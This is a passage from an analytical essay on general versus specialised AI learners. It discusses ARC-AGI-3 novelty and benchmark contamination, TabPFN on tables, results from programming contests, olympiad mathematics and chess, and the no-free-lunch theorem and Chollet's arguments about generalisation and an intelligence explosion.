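Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It recorded objects, coordinates and rules in a compact algebraic shorthand that it invented for each game, such as "extend8 to3" for a change to one mechanism. In a separate test, where it could also write and run code, it started a maze game by writing a program for navigation, then added one for combat and another for patrolling guards, and checked its predictions against what happened in the game. A system that merely recognised a stored game would have little need to build its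 model of the rules piece by piece. This is good evidence of learning within a task, though the parts Astra used to build its models may have been familiar.

Defenders of breadth can also cite robot control. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2 controls robots substantially better than its predecessors, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated two-armed robot, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1. However, it could still have had a great deal of training on related tasks.

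### Whether a task is new to the model

The ARC-AGI-3 games are new to the people who play them, but whether they are new to a model depends on its training, and its score doesn't reveal whether they are. Suppose a model had trained on a million kinds of game. It would need only about 20 bits to identify which kind it was facing, and a single frame, with 4,096 cells and 16 possible colours, can carry up to 16,384 bits. Such a model could play efficiently almost from the start, so the number of actions it takes doesn't show whether it recognised the game from training or worked out unfamiliar rules by experiment.

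The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened to its earlier benchmarks. It kept the test puzzles private, which prevents a model from memorising them. But the private puzzles resembled the public ones, and a correct answer is easy to verify. A developer can therefore ask a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, train it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeat. After millions of puzzles, a new one closely resembles many in the training data, so the model needs to adapt very little to solve it.

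The foundation's evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids of plain integers, with no mention of ARC or of colours, but it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the colour code used in ARC puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained many ARC puzzles. This evidence does not show whether Google generated the puzzles deliberately or collected them incidentally from the web, or how much they contributed to the score.

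Differences between public and private results support the same conclusion. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found that all eight systems with scores on both sets of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles did worse on the less accessible set, by 5 to 38 percentage points. The survey attributes the gap to harder puzzles, so familiarity with the public ones is only one possible cause. There is also evidence that a system can do fairly well on such puzzles without being broad. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

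ARC-AGI-3's designers took more care over novelty. They compared games in pairs, checking whether a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If two solutions of 1,000 lines each could be merged into 1,000 lines or fewer, the games were probably too alike. This is a practical test for shared structure, but a lenient one, since a pair with a merged program of 1,100 lines would pass. The designers also tried to avoid similarities with existing video games. They could not compare their games with commercial models' training data, because the companies do not publish it.

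That data may have changed since the launch. Claude Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high as the previous record holder on the standard harness. The foundation credited stronger reasoning, but Anthropic has not explained the gain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public, and could have trained it on puzzles of the same type without seeing the test games.

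Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, provides an independent check. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, a statistical tie with two other models, and its lead over the older Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have recognised them rather than learned them by playing. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on games of the genre, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

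Comparing results from different dates does not settle the question either. Models finished before March 2026 scored below 1%, and they could have seen little of the format except a preview from the previous summer. Later models scored far higher, which may have been because developers trained them on similar games. But the later models were also better at mathematics and programming, and the early ones had to play without access to their earlier reasoning.

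ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize's games are deterministic, have fixed goals, and share one narrow format. Mike Knoop, another co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". According to Faisal, the next version, planned for early 2027, will require a system to create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

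More informative tests would vary how familiar a task is while holding its difficulty fixed, as McCoy and colleagues did with ciphers. Researchers with access to the training data could also search it for the test tasks. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17, yet the model answered about 80% of such problems correctly, so it had not simply memorised the answers. But the same text must have contained many other sums and explanations of how to add. Most of the test problems were therefore new to GPT-3 even though addition was familiar, and a search for exact matches cannot determine whether the task is each individual problem or addition in general.

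## Specialised and general systems compared on the same tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to do each task worse than a specialist would. Their argument implies that a specialist should beat a generalist on the same task, at least if both have the same resources. By late 2026 both kinds of system had worked on similar problems in several fields, but they seldom had the same resources. One was usually newer or larger, or used far more computing power.

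### Predicting from tables

Much scientific and business data comes in tables, such as one with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. The usual task is to predict one column, such as whether a patient has diabetes, from the others. For about twenty years, the best tool was usually a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree makes a prediction by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about a row, such as whether the patient is over 60. Boosting adds many small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. To get the best results, the user tries many settings on the table and keeps the ones that work. This procedure suits almost any table, but it produces a specialist model that fits only the table it was trained on.

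Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, replaced the procedure with TabPFN, a transformer that learns a new table in context. They trained it on about 100 million artificial tables and no real ones. To make each table, their program randomly draws a size, a number of columns and a diagram of causes and effects. For every row, it feeds noise into the variables at the top of the diagram and computes the rest from their causes. The links can be small neural networks, decision trees or rules that sort numbers into categories, and each adds a little more noise. The program then picks some variables as columns and another as the value to predict. It also distorts values and leaves gaps to imitate the faults in real tables.

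During training, the transformer receives artificial tables with some answers hidden, and the outer loop adjusts its weights to predict those answers better. Each table is one task, and the program that generates the tables defines the task distribution. The transformer therefore approximates the Bayes mixture for that distribution. Given a real table, it uses the labelled rows as examples and predicts the missing answers in a single pass.

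Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows. They scored each method on each dataset from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. On tasks that involved predicting categories, TabPFN averaged 0.939 with its default settings, while CatBoost, a leading tree method, averaged 0.822 even after tuning. On tasks that involved predicting numbers, they averaged 0.923 and 0.875. TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest rivals that had been tuned for four hours. CatBoost still won on some datasets, and TabPFN ran on a graphics card, which the researchers say would not have helped the other methods.

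TabPFN's time of 2.8 seconds excludes its training, which took two weeks on eight graphics cards. But the model was trained only once, and two weeks is as long as four hours of tuning on each of 84 tables. Ignoring the difference in hardware, TabPFN would save time overall if it were used on more than 84 tables.

Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, has since raised the limit from 10,000 rows to a million. TabPFN's main rival has been AutoGluon, a system that trains, tunes and combines many models for each table. According to *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), a tuned version of the model beat AutoGluon at predicting numbers and came close at predicting categories. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that a version given extra computing time led AutoGluon by over 100 Elo points, which means winning about 64% of comparisons, while taking a tenth of the time. The models AutoGluon combined included an earlier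 TabPFN, so even the system tuned to each table relied partly on a general learner.

The developer reported these results itself, although on a public benchmark called TabArena. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) describes TabArena as giving every method the same training and test rows from each dataset. Methods can run with default settings, after tuning, or as a tuned ensemble. But only two of TabArena's 51 datasets have more than 100,000 rows, according to figures in *TabAbax* (2026), a report on a competing model. A lead on TabArena is therefore weak evidence of how well a method handles large tables.

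*Beyond IID* (2026) introduced a harder benchmark, BeyondArena, with 142 datasets chosen from 1,128 candidates. It compared three TabPFN-style models, which learn purely in context, with eight conventional methods that the researchers tuned to each dataset. The in-context learners did significantly better on half the datasets, and at least one matched the best conventional method on another 20%. They clearly lost on 42 datasets (about 30%). Several of the researchers develop TabPFN or a similar model, so the losses they report are more persuasive than the wins.

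After the researchers controlled for other differences between datasets, only two properties predicted a poor result for the in-context learners. One was having more than 100,000 training rows. The other was a grouped test, in which the model has to predict for a hospital or country that is not in its training rows.

*TabPFN-3.5*, published by Prior Labs in September 2026, claims first place on both TabArena and BeyondArena. The model's most accurate version won 96% of comparisons on TabArena against the best conventional method, a tuned neural network called RealMLP, and 79% on BeyondArena. Tuned neural networks still did better on large datasets, grouped datasets and those that test predictions about a later period. When Prior Labs left out datasets with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched them on the grouped and later-period tests. However, in some datasets the company let its models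 use a column identifying the group, which BeyondArena's own procedure removes. Results can also differ by field. The title of one comparison on medical data states its conclusion: *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*.

The sceptics' prediction therefore fails on most small and medium-sized tables. It holds up better on large ones, probably because a good prior matters most when examples are few, and a specialist can learn almost everything it needs from a million rows. The weakness on grouped data may instead come from having too few such tables among the artificial ones. Prior Labs adjusted its program to produce tables better suited to grouped data, and the new model did better on such data, though it had changed in other ways too.

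A sceptic can rightly reply that TabPFN is itself a specialist in tables, since it cannot translate a sentence or play a game. But the sceptic then concedes that a learner fitted to a whole class of tasks can beat learners fitted to each task.

### Programming contests

At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), secondary-school students write programs to solve six problems worth 100 points each. They can submit up to 50 programs per problem, and hidden tests determine the score. OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a version of its general reasoning model o1. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained o1 further with reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, then added a human-designed strategy.

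The strategy split each problem into the subtasks that earn partial credit and sampled 10,000 programs for each subtask. It ran these programs on test inputs the model had written and grouped the ones that gave the same outputs. A scoring formula tuned on earlier contests ranked the groups and determined which programs to submit.

OpenAI later gave the same problems to its next general model, o3, without this strategy. It sampled about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. The table also gives ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest website.

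| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score, 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | – |
| o1-ioi without the hand-built strategy | 1807 | 156 (random choice of programs) |
| o1-ioi with the hand-built strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 396 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi would have scored 362, so it had generated programs good enough for gold but failed to select them. During training, o3 learned to check its own work, often by writing a slow, simple program that was almost certainly right and comparing its outputs with those of a fast program before submitting the fast one.

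Specialising a general model raised its Codeforces rating by 541 points, and replacing the specialised system with o3, the next general model, added another 510. OpenAI concluded that o3 did not need hand-built strategies, but o3 was also a newer model with more training, so the second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialisation.

NVIDIA's researchers took the specialised approach further. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems by adding a contest-specific selection procedure to a general model. For the 2026 contest, described in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) also trained the model itself on solutions to past contest problems. The model submitted ten dissimilar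 programs in each round and used their scores to write better ones, until it had used all 50 submissions.

The system scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. It kept to the contest's limits on time, submissions and internet access, but used up to 760 graphics processors. The organisers did not supervise the run. Most of the system's success did not depend on adjustments made for that contest, since it averaged 522 over five later runs without the special procedure for the last round.

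Ficek and colleagues also measured how well several models do with a single attempt at each problem. They used training solutions from two general models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2. "Active parameters" are the weights a model uses at any one step.

| Model | Active parameters | Share of IOI 2025 points in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano, general | 3 billion | 21.7% |
| The same, tuned for contests | 3 billion | 48.5% |
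| Nemotron-3-Ultra, general | 55 billion | 45.5% |
| The same, tuned on DeepSeek-V4-Flash's solutions | 55 billion | 50.7% |
| The same, tuned on GLM-5.2's solutions | 55 billion | 59.4% |
| GLM-5.2, general | – | 66.0% |

Tuning improved both Nemotron models and made the small one slightly better than the untuned large one. But neither beat GLM-5.2, which NVIDIA had not trained for contests. These results come from single attempts, so they don't show how GLM-5.2 would have done with the same search procedure and 760 processors.

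OpenAI continued with general models. In July 2026 one of them competed in the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan, which OpenAI sponsored. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness that let it use more computation. It solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human, though one problem took about three hours. OpenAI says that it does not train its systems for particular competitions. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI also won the division for open-ended problems, where the organisers had chosen a problem to favour the humans. Both divisions compared the system only with people, so the results do not show how it ranks against specialised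 software.

### Olympiad mathematics

In 2024 Google DeepMind tried the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad with AlphaProof, a system built to find proofs in Lean. Lean is a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and people first translated the problems into it. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems and reached the silver-medal standard. KultureGeek's *Des IA décrochent un score parfait à un célèbre concours de mathématiques* (2026) reports that it needed two to three days, whereas contestants have nine hours.

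A year later, general reasoning models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary language. They attempted different problems and were a year newer, so this was not a controlled comparison either. But their results showed that a system could reach gold without the formal language and proof search that Google had built AlphaProof around.

In 2026 several systems earned all 42 points at the olympiad, as did only seven of the 666 human contestants. KultureGeek names Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0. It also reports that the investor Deedy Das got perfect scores from Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and from a system by Axiom Math, a company that focuses on mathematics. When specialised and general systems both get full marks, the olympiad can no longer show which is better. A computer can confirm a proof in Lean without a human judge,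 an advantage that the score does not measure.

### Chess and protein structure

Specialists still lead by a wide margin in chess. In April 2026 the engines Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero were rated 3652 and 3444 on a list that compares chess programs, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) estimate ratings of 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the scale of the website Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. The two scales are not comparable, but the engines are clearly stronger. Bhaskar and colleagues treat the judgement of a strong engine with enough time as the correct answer.

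They also built QUEEN, a small specialist designed to explain its moves in words. It connects Leela's neural network, which plays well but cannot explain anything, to a small language model. QUEEN first learned from 15,000 positions with explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers then had it analyse the positions that would follow its best candidate moves, combine these analyses into a better explanation, and train on the result. After seven rounds, its rating had risen from 1782 to 2697. By the usual rating formula, it should score about 95% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. It has roughly a thousandth as many parameters as the largest models.

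General models are improving at chess too, though they remain much weaker than the engines. In December 2025, *LLM CHESS* found that only one of the language models it tested, o3, played better than the average chess.com user, who is rated 611. Bhaskar and colleagues rated two models above 2000, and both already had stronger successors by the time their paper appeared.

Protein structure is the sceptics' main example, but it is a weaker test than chess. DeepMind designed AlphaFold to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and trained it on more than 100,000 experimentally determined structures. It was far more accurate than earlier methods, but those were also specialised. Goldfeder and colleagues do not compare it with a general system. A proper test of their prediction would need a general system trained on the same data and developed with similar effort.

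### Learning a new task and building a tool for it

People cannot work out a protein's shape by looking at its sequence, but they built AlphaFold, which can predict it. This example separates two abilities that the debate often conflates: being best at a fixed, known task and becoming competent soonest at an unfamiliar one. Goldfeder and colleagues are judging the first ability when they say that Magnus Carlsen is bad at chess, and the second when they propose to measure intelligence by how fast a system acquires new skills.

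Which system does better can depend on the task. Stockfish would beat any language model at chess, but it could not make a move in an ARC-AGI-3 game, where the best general models now complete most levels. TabPFN does worse than tuned methods on many very large tables, but it makes good predictions on a small new table within seconds.

A general learner can also do a task indirectly, by building a specialist. It has to find out what counts as a good answer, collect or generate examples, choose a method, write the program and test the result. None of these steps requires being good at the task. A programmer who plays chess badly can write an engine that beats the world champion, because the programmer only has to understand the rules and how a computer can search through moves.

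*Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) examined 29 chess engines that AI coding agents had written from scratch in a wide range of programming languages. Several appear to be the first open-source chess engines in their language. The study treats two more engines separately, one in Mojo that worked but played very weakly and one that an expert had steered throughout. The engines are clear evidence that general systems can build specialised tools. Unlike AlphaFold's designers, though, the agents did not have to invent a method, because programmers have published methods for writing chess engines for decades.

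Some of these tools serve only one problem. For example, o3 wrote simple programs to check its contest answers, and GPT-6 Astra wrote a navigation program while playing a maze game. In the last round of the 2026 olympiad, NVIDIA's system wrote 50 programs to generate and check test inputs for each problem, plus a script to rank its candidate solutions. NVIDIA's researchers had designed that procedure, whereas o3 developed its checks in training.

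General models also help to train specialists. The contest model trained with GLM-5.2's help still scored lower than GLM-5.2 on single attempts, at 59.4% against 66.0%. QUEEN ended up more than 600 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, which was used for its initial training. The results probably differ because QUEEN could keep improving after that stage, as Leela's network helped it assess each position well and Stockfish could identify its mistakes.

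In both cases people chose the goal and designed the training. Agents also did less well at some of the preparatory work. *Beyond IID* reports limited success using agents to select and clean datasets, and everything was checked by hand. Nothing here shows an agent on its own taking an unsolved scientific problem and producing a specialist like AlphaFold.

### When each kind of system does better

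Plentiful data for one task favours a specialist. Chess is an extreme case, since the rules never change and an engine can generate as many practice games as it needs by playing itself. Large tabular datasets are a milder case. When a task offers only a few hundred examples, a learner has to rely mostly on knowledge from outside the task, and a general learner has more of it.

Training on many tasks helps with another task only if they share structure. Columns in different tables are related in similar ways, which is why artificial tables could prepare TabPFN for real ones. Contest programming and olympiad mathematics both reward careful reasoning, so practice at one may help with the other. Top-level chess depends heavily on searching through moves and judging positions that occur only in chess, and a model gains little skill at either from training on medical or legal text.

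Cost matters as well. If a specialist costs *F* to build and *c*ₛ per use, and a general system costs *c*_g per use, a specialist of equal quality pays for itself after

$$n=\frac{F}{c_g-c_s}$$

uses. Suppose that tuning a small model costs $10,000 and cuts the cost of each answer from 11 cents to 1 cent. It pays for itself after 100,000 answers. NVIDIA's small contest model shows that such savings are possible, since it slightly outscored a general model with 18 times as many active parameters. For tables the costs can run the other way. *Beyond IID* found that in-context learners cost much less to set up than tuned methods but were expensive to run. Someone who needs one set of predictions would favour TabPFN, while a bank that scores millions of transactions with the same model might prefer trees.

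A task that changes quickly favours the general learner. Suppose a general system gets 90% of answers right from the first day, and a specialist gets 95% right but takes 30 days to build. If the task changes after *T* days, someone who uses no system while waiting for the specialist gets more right answers in total only if 0.95(*T* − 30) is greater than 0.90*T*, which means *T* must be more than 570. They can instead use the general system for the first 30 days and then switch. The specialist's five extra right answers per hundred over the remaining *T* − 30 days must then justify building it.

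Specialised systems stay useful for less time because general systems keep improving. OpenAI's hand-built strategy for o1-ioi raised its olympiad score from 156 to 213 in 2024. Within about six months, OpenAI had a general model that scored 396 on the same problems without that strategy.

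## Whether the sceptics' point has been conceded

One can call Stockfish, TabPFN and GPT-5.6 Sol specialised, but for different reasons. Stockfish can only play chess. TabPFN learns new tasks by itself, but only from tables. GPT-5.6 Sol can work on almost any subject, though it plays chess far worse than Stockfish. Whether the phrase "a specialist in a distribution of tasks" concedes the sceptics' point depends on which of these they mean by "specialised".

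### Three meanings of "specialised"

A learner can be specialised in three senses. In the weakest sense it is *biased*, meaning that its accuracy, averaged over all possible problems, is no better than chance. Every learner is biased in this sense, by the no-free-lunch theorem. A learner is *uneven* if it is better at some real tasks than at others, and *confined* if it is competent only at a fixed list of tasks, so that someone has to rebuild it before it can do anything new.

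Deep Blue was biased, uneven and confined to chess. A person is also biased and uneven, but can learn chess without being redesigned for it. Confinement also has degrees. Laplace's rule can learn the probability of heads for any coin whose probability is fixed, but someone would have to rewrite the rule before it could learn that heads and tails alternate.

The sceptics' arguments prove different things, and some of their conclusions need more than the argument supplies.

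| Argument | What it shows | Conclusion | What the conclusion needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-free-lunch theorem | Every learner is biased | No system can succeed at every computable task | Nothing more |
| No-free-lunch theorem | Every learner is biased | There will be no intelligence explosion | A limit on real tasks, such as designing AI |
| Finite resources | Learners are uneven when their tasks share little | Specialists will beat broad systems | Large losses on the tasks that matter |
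| Evolution, and human weakness at chess | Humans are uneven | Humans are not general | Humans are confined |
| Failures of small transformers on unfamiliar kinds of function | Those networks are confined | In-context learning only selects among familiar methods | Larger networks are confined too |

Goldfeder and colleagues' argument about humans shifts within a sentence from the claim that people can adapt only to a limited range of tasks to the claim that they are better at some tasks than others. They write that people are incapable of adapting to many tasks outside the range that evolution prepared them for, but they add the words "at a high level". Their example, Carlsen's chess, shows only the second claim.

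Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, cites better evidence of human unevenness than chess. In experiments, people looked for a route through a set of points on a flat surface. With few points, they quickly found nearly the shortest route. When asked for the longest route instead, they did worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. People are also good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three and practically helpless in four. Chollet suggests that they solve such puzzles by perception, using parts of the brain that evolved for navigating on the ground.

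These comparisons are more telling than Carlsen's because performance drops sharply when the task barely changes. But people understand at once what "longest" means, and a programmer could write the simple rule in a few minutes. Chollet accepts that tools and cooperation make people more general, although he thinks the gain is incremental and leaves them far from universal.

### From no free lunch to no intelligence explosion

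In 2017 Chollet argued from the no-free-lunch theorem that a "seed AI" could have no general problem-solving ability to improve, so there would be no intelligence explosion.

The theorem shows only that the seed AI and every successor it designed would be biased. They would all have the same average performance over all possible problems, but this doesn't limit their skill at real ones. Under the theorem, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra also have the same average, yet Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 six months later. People directed that progress, so it was not an intelligence explosion, but it could not have happened if equal averages ruled out large improvements on real tasks.

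A proof that every AI is confined to a limited range of tasks would not rule out an intelligence explosion unless people had to do all the rebuilding of AI systems. The forecast requires a system that is good at designing AI, which is one kind of task. A reader commenting on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked what to call an intelligence that specialises in creating other specialised intelligences. Such a system could be useless at medicine and still build a program that was good at it.

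By 2019 Chollet had qualified his premise. He notes that "every possible problem" in the theorem refers to a uniform distribution, which does not describe the tasks that matter in our universe. He also sees no reason to treat human learning efficiency as an upper limit. People might build systems that generalise better than humans or over a broader range of tasks, and he would call those systems more intelligent. He still rejects the idea of universal intelligence.

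The forecast may be wrong for other reasons, such as improvements becoming harder to make. If the first redesign adds 10 points of skill and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. If each redesign adds at least as much as the last, the total gain has no limit. The no-free-lunch theorem has no bearing on which case is more realistic.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* identifies the kind of result sceptics would need. Its author finds the no-free-lunch theorems uninteresting, because nobody needs a system that performs well in all environments, only in most of them. But a stronger theorem might be true, one showing that any generalist would be hopelessly worse than a specialist.

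The post illustrates this with social, spatial and scientific ability, each scored from 0 to 100. A system's power is the product of its three scores, which favours balance. Suppose the following systems are equally hard to build.

| Social, spatial, scientific | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

The most lopsided system is the most powerful, even though the formula penalises weaknesses. The argument then depends on whether specialists can work together. If joining a social specialist to a spatial one gives scores of 21, 21 and 5, as the post supposes, the combined power is only 2,205. If each kept its full strength, the scores would be 100, 100 and 5, and the combined power would be 50,000.

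Wei Dai, a frequent writer on the forum, objected that humans took up chemical engineering, programming and hundreds of other fields before evolution had produced a specialist in any of them. This would be strange if building a general intelligence and letting it specialise were a poor way to get good at something. The post's author replied that most animals have extremely specialised intelligence, and that people score low on measures that do not take humans as the standard.

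The author also thought that decades of progress in narrow AI, with little in general AI, should lower our confidence that general intelligence is feasible. That was reasonable at the time, but general models have since overtaken specially built systems in programming contests and olympiad mathematics. The post also suggests that the most dangerous AI might combine a bare minimum of general intelligence with an overwhelming advantage in one area, and this idea has held up better. If it is right, specialisation would offer none of the reassurance that Chollet drew from it in 2017.

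### Algorithms that take their bias as an input

The theorem also seems to imply that we have no more reason to trust one learning algorithm than another. Wolpert drew this conclusion about cross-validation, a standard way to choose between algorithms. In a simple version, a researcher trains several algorithms on half of the data and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors on the other half. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one that makes the most errors, and in Wolpert's view it is just as justified.

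Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, reply that the theorem concerns functions that take only data and return a rule. Many standard algorithms need a second input that contains the user's assumptions. Bayesian methods need a prior. Empirical risk minimisation, which picks the rule with the fewest errors on the training data, needs a hypothesis space to pick from. The procedure is generic because it can work with rules about shape or rules about colour, and the bias belongs to the hypothesis space it is given.

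It makes little sense to ask whether such a procedure is good in itself. Sterkenburg and Grünwald ask instead whether it does as well as possible with the assumptions it receives. For the simple version of cross-validation, with *m* candidate algorithms and *n* examples, they prove that

$$\text{expected error}\ \le\ \min_k\,\mathcal E_k+\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}$$

where ℰₖ is the expected error of candidate *k* after training on the first half of the data. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, the last term is about 0.026. If the best candidate has an error of 5% and the worst 50%, cross-validation has an expected error of at most 7.6%. The same proof in reverse shows that anti-cross-validation has an expected error of at least 47.4%.

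The guarantee for cross-validation does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem. If all possible labellings are equally likely, every candidate will have an error of about 50%, so choosing the best is no better than choosing the worst. When the candidates' errors differ, cross-validation does better than choosing the candidate with the worst validation score, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald cannot imagine a condition that would yield an interesting guarantee for that opposite method. Their proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. The user must still justify the choice of candidates, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that justifying those assumptions can lead to further assumptions without end.

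On their account, the theorem still shows that no algorithm whose only input is data can be universal. For each such algorithm, there is some situation where it does badly and another does well. These algorithms include any generic procedure once someone has supplied its hypothesis space.

A meta-trained network doesn't fit this scheme well. Once trained, TabPFN takes only data as input, and its assumptions about tables are in its weights. Someone who knows that a quantity rises and falls with the seasons can give TabPFN a different prior only by changing the program that generates its artificial tables and repeating two weeks of training. The trained network is therefore the kind of algorithm the theorem covers.

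The outer loop that produced the learner is closer to a generic procedure, because it takes the task distribution as an input. The same optimiser can produce a learner for coins, scrambled digits or tables. The loop is not perfectly generic, because the architecture and the optimiser add their own bias, like the one in Baxter's family of hypothesis spaces.

Language models fall in between. A user can write in the prompt that the outputs follow a straight line, and the model may then draw a different generalisation from the same examples. But the model may also ignore the instruction, whereas a Bayesian algorithm has to use the prior it receives. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that cleanly separating method from assumptions is much more contentious in deep learning. Their defence is strong for conventional algorithms and fairly strong for outer loops. It is weakest for trained networks,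 which people usually have in mind when they call an AI general.

### Who has to justify the distribution

Defenders of general learners usually answer the theorem by saying that real tasks are regular. Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss two versions of this answer, which Giraud-Carrier and Provost distinguished in 2005. The weak assumption is that whatever produces our learning problems makes some of them more probable than others. The strong assumption is that we know the resulting distribution well enough for it to be useful.

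The weak assumption, that tasks are not uniformly distributed, is hard to deny, and Wolpert accepts it as the reason some algorithms do better in practice. But it does not favour any particular algorithm. Tasks in which the third label usually reverses the first two are as far from uniform as tasks in which all three usually match, yet they require opposite predictions of the third label. Meta-learning needs something like the strong assumption, since it treats the training tasks as evidence of what later tasks will be like.

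Wolpert also argued that users must show that the true distribution suits their algorithm, because as many distributions favour algorithm A over B as favour B over A. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this count gives every distribution equal weight, which repeats the uniform assumption at a higher level. They think Wolpert has to justify that assumption.

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz made a similar objection in 2017. Someone who considers all infinite sequences of coin flips equally likely is certain that the share of heads will approach one half and that no computer program could produce the sequence, even though this view may seem to assume nothing. Schurz called people with this view "strongly biased" because, before seeing any data, they rule out learning. In his 2021 paper on meta-induction, Wolpert took up Schurz's work and again appealed to priors other than the uniform one.

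Schurz is right that the uniform distribution is not neutral, so the theorem gives no reason to presume that learning will fail. But this does not show that any other distribution is correct. Someone who meta-trains a network still has to choose its training tasks and hope that they suit the tasks it will face later.

### Whether the generality is borrowed

The best objection to the view that meta-learning removes the opposition between specialist and generalist rests on this choice of distribution. People wrote the program that generates TabPFN's tables and chose the families of tasks in the experiments with small transformers. If a learner is broad only because someone gave it a broad distribution, the generality may belong to that person, or to evolution in the case of humans.

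Chollet's distinction between two kinds of generalisation makes this objection precise. *System-centric generalisation* is the ability to handle situations that are new to the system. *Developer-aware generalisation* is the ability to handle situations that are new to both the system and its developer. A network that trained on scrambled digits and then learned to classify clothing shows only the first kind, because its developers knew about the clothing pictures when they designed it.

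Counting the developer matters because a developer can give a program skill without giving it much ability to learn. The developer can write the solution into the program, or provide so much training data that almost every situation resembles one in memory. Chollet points out that, given unlimited examples, a lookup table that returns the answer stored for the most similar past input could master any video game. His real-world example is OpenAI Five, which beat leading players of the video game *Dota 2* after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

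Humans do well by the stricter standard. Chollet treats evolution as the developer and observes that people today handle situations no earlier human had experienced. He compares this with physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running in the savannah, yet people climb Mount Everest and swim across lakes. They could not survive on the surface of Venus, however, so he would call both the body and the mind general only in a limited sense.

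The origin of an ability therefore doesn't settle how far it extends. Every learner needs assumptions that come from somewhere. If borrowed assumptions kept a learner from being general, no learner could be general, and the objection would apply to people as much as to TabPFN. Chollet describes innate assumptions as the source of people's ability to generalise, rather than a limit on it.

The objection is more effective as a warning about evidence. If developers expected a kind of task and trained for it, success on that task is little evidence of how the system will handle something they did not expect. The objection is also right that these systems depend on their developers. TabPFN could not have repaired its own weakness on grouped data, and to that extent it was confined. Prior Labs addressed the weakness by training a new model. DeepSeek has automated part of this work by having a program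 invent training tasks, but its researchers still decided what kinds of task it would produce.

### A word that fits every learner

If "specialised" means "biased", then agreeing that a general learner is specialised, as the meta-learning claim implies, concedes nothing to the sceptics about what it can do. Every possible learner is specialised in this sense, including Deep Blue and every human, so the word can't distinguish a chess engine from a system that learns chess, medicine and programming.

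Goldfeder and colleagues make "general" equally uninformative by requiring it to cover everything. They sort definitions of AGI by two questions: whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and how wide the range of tasks is. The range can be all tasks, all important tasks, all tasks humans can do, or all important tasks humans can do. They accept none of these ranges as both achievable and general, so by their standard no system could be called general.

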